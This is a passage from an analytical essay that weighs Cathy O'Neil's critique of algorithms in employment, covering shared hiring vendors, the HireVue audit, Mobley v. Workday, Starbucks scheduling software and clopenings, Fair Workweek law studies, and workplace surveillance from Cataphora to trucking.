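It is harder to say how much of this the vendor caused. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Patrick Kline and two colleagues, who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was very close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But Kline's team had designed its applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even managers who had never met would probably agree about some of them. Bommasani and colleagues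 had no measure of ability, and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people the vendor rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs with some applicants in common, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. O'Neil was therefore right that a common vendor concentrates rejections on the same people, but no applicant in these data was rejected by every model. Most of the jobs were white-collar, and a supermarket applicant with three employers in reach can't make 25 applications.

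### ORCAA and the HireVue audit

O'Neil founded the auditing firm ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing) in October 2016, expecting employers to worry that their hiring software might break the law, but she told the Super Data Science Podcast that they mostly didn't. Her model for the work was an earlier case for the Illinois attorney general against a payday lender. Using the company's own data, she showed that compulsory insurance of no real use had raised the effective interest rate above 500% a year, in a state with a limit of about 36%. One graph persuaded the judge to order repayment. She was frustrated that nobody used the measurement again, when regulators could have required every lender to report it each quarter, and she wants that kind of required reporting for hiring software.

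She describes her work as auditing bureaucracies, because the question is how an organisation treats people, whether or not it uses a computer. ORCAA often begins with an "ethical matrix", a table that lists the people a system affects down one side and their possible concerns along the other. An applicant might worry about a test that marks down her accent, while the employer might worry about lawsuits. The auditors then decide which concerns they need to measure.

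ORCAA's best-known hiring audit was for HireVue, whose software scores recorded job interviews. Over 60% of the Fortune 100 used the software by May 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In January 2021 HireVue announced that ORCAA had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it did not support so broad a claim. It covered only ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. It did not examine facial analysis, which had drawn most of the criticism of HireVue and which the company was then abandoning. The auditors relied more on interviews with applicants, advocates and other interested parties than on tests of the software's results. HireVue also paid for the audit, and readers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement.

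A narrow audit can be sound, and the exaggeration Engler identified was in HireVue's announcement. But a client that controls both the scope and the publicity can use a small audit to give the public a lot of reassurance. O'Neil's more recent proposals would address part of this problem. She told the podcast that some of her competitors will write whatever a client wants to hear for a low fee, and that auditors should have to publish their methods and code even when the results stay private. Outsiders could then see what an auditor had tested, but a client could still leave its most troublesome product out of the contract.

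She also wants every large automated system to have a "cockpit", a panel of measurements covering anything that could go wrong. The idea comes partly from her years in finance, where banks relied on value at risk, an estimate of the loss they would exceed only rarely, say 5% of the time. Traders learned to hide their biggest risks in that 5%. People can game any single number this way, and an average like the one for pymetrics can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. A cockpit for hiring would at least need pass rates for each group at each position, and some way to follow people the system rejected.

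### Audit laws and *Mobley v. Workday*

Few companies will pay for an audit voluntarily. O'Neil said her private clients disappeared after Donald Trump's re-election, when they no longer feared federal enforcement. She then set up OCEAN, a nonprofit that offers data analysis to lawyers whose clients could not afford ORCAA.

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The city's guidance also appears to let a vendor combine data from many employers, a weakness Bommasani and colleagues point out. The same kind of averaging made the pymetrics models look fair.

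In the July 2026 interview O'Neil welcomed two newer laws, one that Illinois had passed that week and one from Connecticut, which she said would require audits from 2027. She mentioned them while discussing hiring software but did not say that either law covers it, and she thought the Illinois one might apply only to AI systems. Such a law could require audits of advanced AI models but not of a points-based personality test. An earlier Illinois law clearly covers hiring, but it does not require audits. Since January 2026 it has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups, and it requires them to tell applicants when they use AI.

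Lawsuits may force more disclosure than these laws do. In her book, O'Neil wondered whether the courts would hold Kronos or its customers responsible for Behm's rejections. *Mobley v. Workday* raises the same question about a much larger vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions.

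In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers if they had handed the screening over to it. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action that other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. To show that it does, the plaintiffs will need records of how it screened the same people at many companies, which no single employer has.

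## Scheduling software and monitoring on the job

Companies that sell hiring tests often also sell employers software for setting shifts. Kronos supplied both Kroger's personality test and Starbucks' scheduling program. O'Neil calls scheduling software "one of the more appalling" weapons of math destruction because it affects huge numbers of people who are already struggling to pay their bills.

### How a program builds a schedule

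A scheduling program starts by forecasting how many customers will come in each hour. It relies mainly on past sales, and some programs adjust for weather or local events. One of O'Neil's examples is a rainy afternoon that drives people out of the park and into cafés.

The program then uses the customer forecast to calculate how many workers the shop needs each hour. Suppose it expects 30, 60 and 20 customers in three successive hours, and one worker can serve 15 an hour. Dividing by 15 and rounding up gives 2, 4 and 2 workers. The shop would pay for 8 hours of work under this schedule, compared with 12 if it kept four people on throughout.

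Finally, the program assigns people to shifts at the lowest cost. Here it could bring in two people for the first two hours and two more for the last two, so nobody would get more than two hours' work. If the company guaranteed three-hour shifts, all four people needed at the peak would have to stay throughout, and the company would again pay for 12 hours. O'Neil says the savings come "straight from employees' pockets", and in this example they do. She also points out that workers used to benefit from the slack, since some could read or even study when the shop was quiet.

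Scheduling software can treat a minimum rest period as a constraint, a condition that every schedule must meet. For each worker, let c be 1 if she closes the shop on Friday night and 0 otherwise, and let o be 1 if she opens it on Saturday morning and 0 otherwise. The constraint c + o ≤ 1 prevents "clopening", or closing late and opening again a few hours later. Because a constraint only removes options, it can raise the cost of the cheapest schedule but never lower it. Suppose each shift lasts eight hours, and the only two people who can run the shop alone earn $15 and $20 an hour. The cheapest schedule gives both shifts to the $15 worker and costs $240, but the rule requires them to work one shift each, which raises the cost to $280. The rule would add no cost if a second $15 worker were available.

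O'Neil compares scheduling software with just-in-time manufacturing, in which Japanese carmakers ordered parts as they needed them instead of paying to store them. Unlike car parts, workers called in at short notice may have to arrange childcare first.

### Jannette Navarro and Starbucks

O'Neil's main example comes from The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014). Jannette Navarro was a 22-year-old single mother who earned $9 an hour at a Starbucks in San Diego. She rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the working week began, so she was constantly looking for someone to mind her four-year-old son. She moved out of her aunt's home partly because of friction over her hours. She had put her business degree on hold, a few credits short of finishing, because she couldn't commit to classes. On the Fourth of July weekend, Starbucks scheduled her until 11 p.m. on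 Friday, from 4 a.m. on Saturday and from 5 a.m. on Sunday. She was afraid she would get fewer hours if she asked for a steadier schedule.

Starbucks responded the day after the story appeared. According to HuffPost, the company promised to revise the software to make hours more consistent, discourage managers from scheduling clopenings and post schedules a week ahead. It later extended the notice to ten days.

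The New York Times checked on these promises in September 2015 in *Starbucks Falls Short After Pledging Better Labor Practices*, which the Center for Popular Democracy, an advocacy group, republished. Most of the five current or recent workers the Times interviewed said they often had a week's notice or less, and two said their stores still used clopenings. In the advocacy group's own survey of about 200 baristas, almost half reported a week's notice or less, according to Time's *Starbucks Hasn't Met Employee Promises, Report Says* (2015), and one in four said clopenings continued, according to Restaurant Business. The respondents had come forward through a website for workers, so people with complaints were probably over-represented. Starbucks maintained that every barista got ten days' notice.

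The two sides may also have meant different things by "clopening." Starbucks said its software required at least eight hours between shifts. That would have ruled out Navarro's five-hour night, but a worker could still close at 10 p.m. and open at 6 a.m. and, with an hour's bus ride each way, have six hours at home. By June 2016, the company required 14 days' notice, according to The Seattle Times' *Starbucks says its scheduling practices have improved* (2016). One Starbucks barista said colleagues at other stores had told her they got three or four days. She also said managers sometimes asked people to take a shift in a tone that made it hard to refuse.

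### How much is the software to blame?

O'Neil traces the trouble to companies telling the software to pursue efficiency and profit. They reward managers for the same thing, often by tying their pay to revenue per hour of staff time. Benton Stokes, who managed two Starbucks stores in Tennessee between 2005 and 2008, told The New York Times that he had a fixed budget of labour hours each week. If he exceeded it, he had to talk to the district manager, and a couple of those conversations led to a written warning. A manager in that position will usually find it easier to change a barista's shift than to ask for more hours, and the barista has little power to object.

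Marshall Fisher, a retail expert at the Wharton School, gave the newspaper a better example of how powerful these incentives are. He once identified a few hundred stores where a large retailer would gain by adding staff. Executives agreed, and no software prevented the change, but the store managers essentially refused because they were so used to being judged on whether they stayed within budget.

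Kronos described its software differently to different newspapers. In 2014 its vice president Charles DeWitt described the software to The New York Times as "like magic", in a passage about cutting labour costs. A few months later he told the *Boston Globe* columnist Dante Ramos that minimising those costs was "an afterthought in the calculation", and that the hard part was matching the skills a shop needed with the times its workers were free. Ramos noted in *Rage Against the Scheduling Machine* (2014) that Kronos's marketing promised to help customers "control labor costs". But the researchers and labour advocates he contacted blamed employers for the schedules, and none blamed Kronos or its competitors.

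DeWitt also made a technical point that supports them. He said schedules made three weeks ahead were typically not much less accurate than those made one week ahead, because the best single predictor of a day's trade is trade on the same day a year earlier. He and others in the business conceded that some stores grow or shrink too fast for this to work, and that forecasts often improve a lot just before the day. But if he was right about ordinary stores, Starbucks could have used the software and still given Navarro more than three days' notice. O'Neil's description of programs that respond to every rain shower makes short notice look more necessary than it was.

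The software still made a difference. Ramos recalled that managers who wrote schedules by hand often repeated last week's shifts because starting over was a hassle. Once a program could produce a new schedule in seconds, workers lost some of that accidental stability. The program also gave managers an excuse. In TechTarget's *Kronos shift scheduling software a grind for Starbucks worker* (2015), an Atlanta barista said her managers blamed the computer and claimed they couldn't change its schedule. Starbucks had told Nation's Restaurant News that managers could make changes. Kronos would not comment on how its customers used the product, though it was planning an add-on to track how much each worker's hours changed.

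Most of the harm therefore came from the employer's instructions, which the software made easy to carry out. This fits O'Neil's point about objectives better than her claim that scheduling software is "entirely opaque". Her evidence for that claim is that workers often don't know when they will have to work. Short notice is itself harmful, but it doesn't show that the software is opaque, since a secret program could give a month's notice and a manager scheduling by hand could give only an hour's. Publishing the code wouldn't give workers more notice.

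She also describes a feedback loop in which erratic hours kept Navarro out of college, which kept her in the oversupplied pool of low-wage workers, and that oversupply lets companies impose erratic hours. The first step is easy to believe. CBS News reported that another barista paid a colleague $20 to take a shift that clashed with his anatomy exam. Choper, Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Uncertain Time*, likewise treat unstable schedules as the start of a process in which one disadvantage leads to another. The last step is more doubtful. Erratic schedules would have to keep a great many people from qualifying for better work to change the supply of labour much, and O'Neil doesn't estimate how many people they affect in this way.

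### Health, sales and stable hours

The largest body of evidence on these schedules comes from the Shift Project, a research group that surveys hourly workers at large American retail and food chains. Its *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* used answers collected from 27,792 workers at 80 companies in 2016 and 2017. About two-thirds had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules, and half had worked a clopening. Of those whose employer had cancelled a shift in the past month, 43% described themselves as unhappy, compared with 26% of the rest. They were also more likely to sleep badly (82% against 72%). The researchers allowed for wages, household income, family circumstances and many other factors, and found that schedules were more closely associated with well-being than hourly pay was.

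The survey still compares different people at one moment. A badly run shop may cancel shifts and also make its staff miserable in other ways, and the survey can't fully separate the effect of cancelled shifts from that of the other problems.

Seattle's scheduling law, which took effect in 2017, provided a better test. It required large chains to give two weeks' notice of schedules, among other things. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, compared changes among Seattle workers with changes among similar workers elsewhere. After the law, Seattle's workers had more predictable schedules, slept better, were happier and suffered less material hardship, but their psychological distress did not change. The Shift Project's earlier figures had implied that ending on-call shifts alone would reduce distress among affected workers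 by about 15 percentage points. Either the law changed too little of what distresses people, or the earlier comparison had exaggerated the effect of schedules. The Seattle results also rely on workers' own reports, and the city did not assign the new rules at random.

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap around San Francisco and Chicago, which ran for nine months in 2015 and 2016. Some stores adopted a package of measures to make shifts more consistent and predictable and give workers more control over them. Sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, so sales per hour of labour rose by 5.1%. An earlier report of the experiment, which Bauld (2018) described, gave the rise in median sales as 7%. The stores adopted several changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped, and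 28 stores of one chain may not be typical.

Even so, the Gap result counts against O'Neil's assumption that erratic scheduling is profitable, since stable schedules proved profitable there. Other chains probably hadn't noticed this for much the same reason that they don't notice the good applicants they reject. A manager can see the wages she saves on a quiet afternoon, but not the sales she loses because staff are tired or missing. If that is common, the pursuit of profit conflicts less with workers' interests than O'Neil thinks, although a company won't find out until somebody runs the experiment.

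### Scheduling laws and the New York settlement

Ten American cities and states now have laws like Seattle's. They usually require two weeks' notice, extra pay for late changes and some limit on clopenings, and they make employers offer spare hours to existing staff before hiring. In *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026) studied five of these laws using surveys of 87,123 workers at 217 companies between 2017 and 2023. They measured how much conditions changed where a law took effect and subtracted the change at the same companies in places without one.

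The share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 13 percentage points, from 45%. The share who had worked a clopening in the past month fell by 8 points, also from 45%. The laws had no clear effect on cancelled shifts or on-call work, and they didn't get people more hours. Business groups had opposed such laws, and one worry was that employers would recover the cost by cutting pay or benefits. Schneider and colleagues found no sign of this. An earlier study by Aaron Yelowitz had found more involuntary part-time work after four of the laws, but Schneider and colleagues object that his data could not properly identify which workers the laws covered. They recruited people for their own survey through Facebook and Instagram ads, and only about 1.1% of those who saw one took part.

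The effects were largest in New York City, where notice improved by 25 points and clopenings fell by 15. In Philadelphia, which has a fairly similar law, notice improved by only about 5 points. The researchers suspect that enforcement explains the difference.

In 2025, eleven years after Starbucks began promising better schedules, New York City settled with the company over violations of its scheduling law. The city's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025) says investigators found more than half a million violations since 2021 at over 300 locations. Most employees never received a regular schedule. The company also routinely cut people's hours by more than 15%, and it hired new staff while refusing extra shifts to part-timers who wanted them. Starbucks agreed to pay more than $35.5 million to over 15,000 workers, plus $3.4 million in penalties and costs.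 Most of the workers would get $50 for each week they had worked between July 2021 and July 2024. Officials blamed the company's decisions and did not mention its software.

New York lets a fast-food worker do a clopening only if she consents in writing and receives an extra $100. In the example above, giving both shifts to the cheaper worker saved $40, so with the premium, a program that minimised cost would avoid the clopening even without a ban. Consent is a weaker protection. *Scheduling in Seattle*, a study done for the city before its law, found that some people agreed to exhausting schedules because they could not get enough hours otherwise.

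Most American workers have none of these rights. Congress did not pass the bills that followed the Navarro story, and San Diego, where she worked, is not one of the ten places with a scheduling law. New York's strong rules cover about 58,000 fast-food workers, according to LaborPress' *Grinding for Justice*, but a much weaker law covers the city's shop workers.

### Cataphora and the Bank of America badges

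Scheduling software uses data about customers, but employers also collect data on how their staff behave. In 2008 the San Francisco company Cataphora was selling a system that searched office emails and messages for ideas. Cataphora assumed that people copy and forward good ideas, so its system looked for passages that spread, tried to filter out jokes and gossip, and traced the rest to their source. A chart then showed employees who produced many ideas as large, dark circles. The system also credited others for passing ideas on.

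O'Neil writes that when the recession came, personnel managers at technology companies used these charts to choose whom to lay off, starting with the small, pale circles. She gives no figures for how many people lost their jobs this way. She objects that the system could count only what people wrote, so someone who gave excellent advice over lunch would look useless. If that person was laid off and went on to earn several patents elsewhere, Cataphora would never find out, just as Kroger never found out about the applicants it rejected. Cataphora closed in 2012, and O'Neil says only that systems like it could become weapons of math destruction.

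O'Neil contrasts Cataphora with a study of a Bank of America call centre. Researchers from MIT had 80 employees in four teams wear electronic badges for six weeks. The badges recorded where people went, their tone of voice, and how much they talked, listened and interrupted. The bank discouraged chatting and scheduled coffee breaks one person at a time, yet the most productive team was the most sociable. When the bank encouraged everyone to socialise, she reports, productivity rose sharply.

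Four teams are too few to show that talking causes good work, and a team that is doing well may have more time to chat. The bank's later change is better evidence, though O'Neil mentions no comparison group. Her contrast with Cataphora doesn't depend on the result, however. The badges were far more intrusive than Cataphora's software, but the bank used what it learned to change a bad rule, whereas Cataphora's customers used the charts to get rid of individuals. A manager could also have used the badges to list the quietest employees.

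### From truckers to office workers

O'Neil interviewed truck drivers for her book. By 2015 many trucks carried devices that logged every time the driver turned or braked, and Swift Transportation had begun to install cameras that filmed both the road and the driver's face. The stated aim was safety, and about 700 American truckers were dying on the roads each year. But companies could also use the data to find the most profitable routes and give each driver a scorecard.

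In 2026 O'Neil told Super Data Science that truckers now work for surveillance systems instead of for themselves. She had loaded trucks as a teenager in the 1980s and remembered the drivers as independent "cowboys". She also remembered many being on drugs, which is a fair argument for some monitoring.

O'Neil understands this change through Taylorism, named after the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, and recommends Harry Braverman's account of it in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Skilled metalworkers once knew which blade to use and how to turn the metal, and their managers mostly kept them supplied. Under Taylor's system, managers studied the workers, wrote down what they knew and built it into how the factory was organised. Less skilled people could then be paid less to feed sheets into a machine. She accepts that this was more efficient and in many ways progress, but objects that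 it transferred knowledge, and therefore bargaining power, from workers to owners.

O'Neil thinks office workers are now getting the same treatment. The hedge fund where she worked years ago recorded her keystrokes to guard against spying. The podcast's host, Jon Krohn, described a newer plan at Meta to record employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. If he described it correctly, the plan is closer to Taylorism than ordinary surveillance is, because the company wants to learn how to do the work. The one advantage O'Neil saw is that well-paid engineers might start to side with truckers.

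Employers may not get better performance from monitoring. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, although it increased stress. The average can hide uses that do improve performance, and monitoring may have other benefits. A camera that prevents a crash may be worth having even if the driver delivers no more freight.

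O'Neil predicts that AI will degrade most workers rather than replace them, leaving them with less skill and lower pay. Krohn offered himself as a partial example. He still has his job, but AI coding tools have wiped out much of the technical advantage he spent 20 years building. O'Neil was less consistent about customer service, where she said AI had already replaced the staff. She said it works badly there, but companies get away with it because the people who call are desperate. This weakens her argument that AI won't replace workers more widely, which rests largely on how bad she finds its writing and music. Employers may accept poor work if it is cheap and customers have nowhere else to go.
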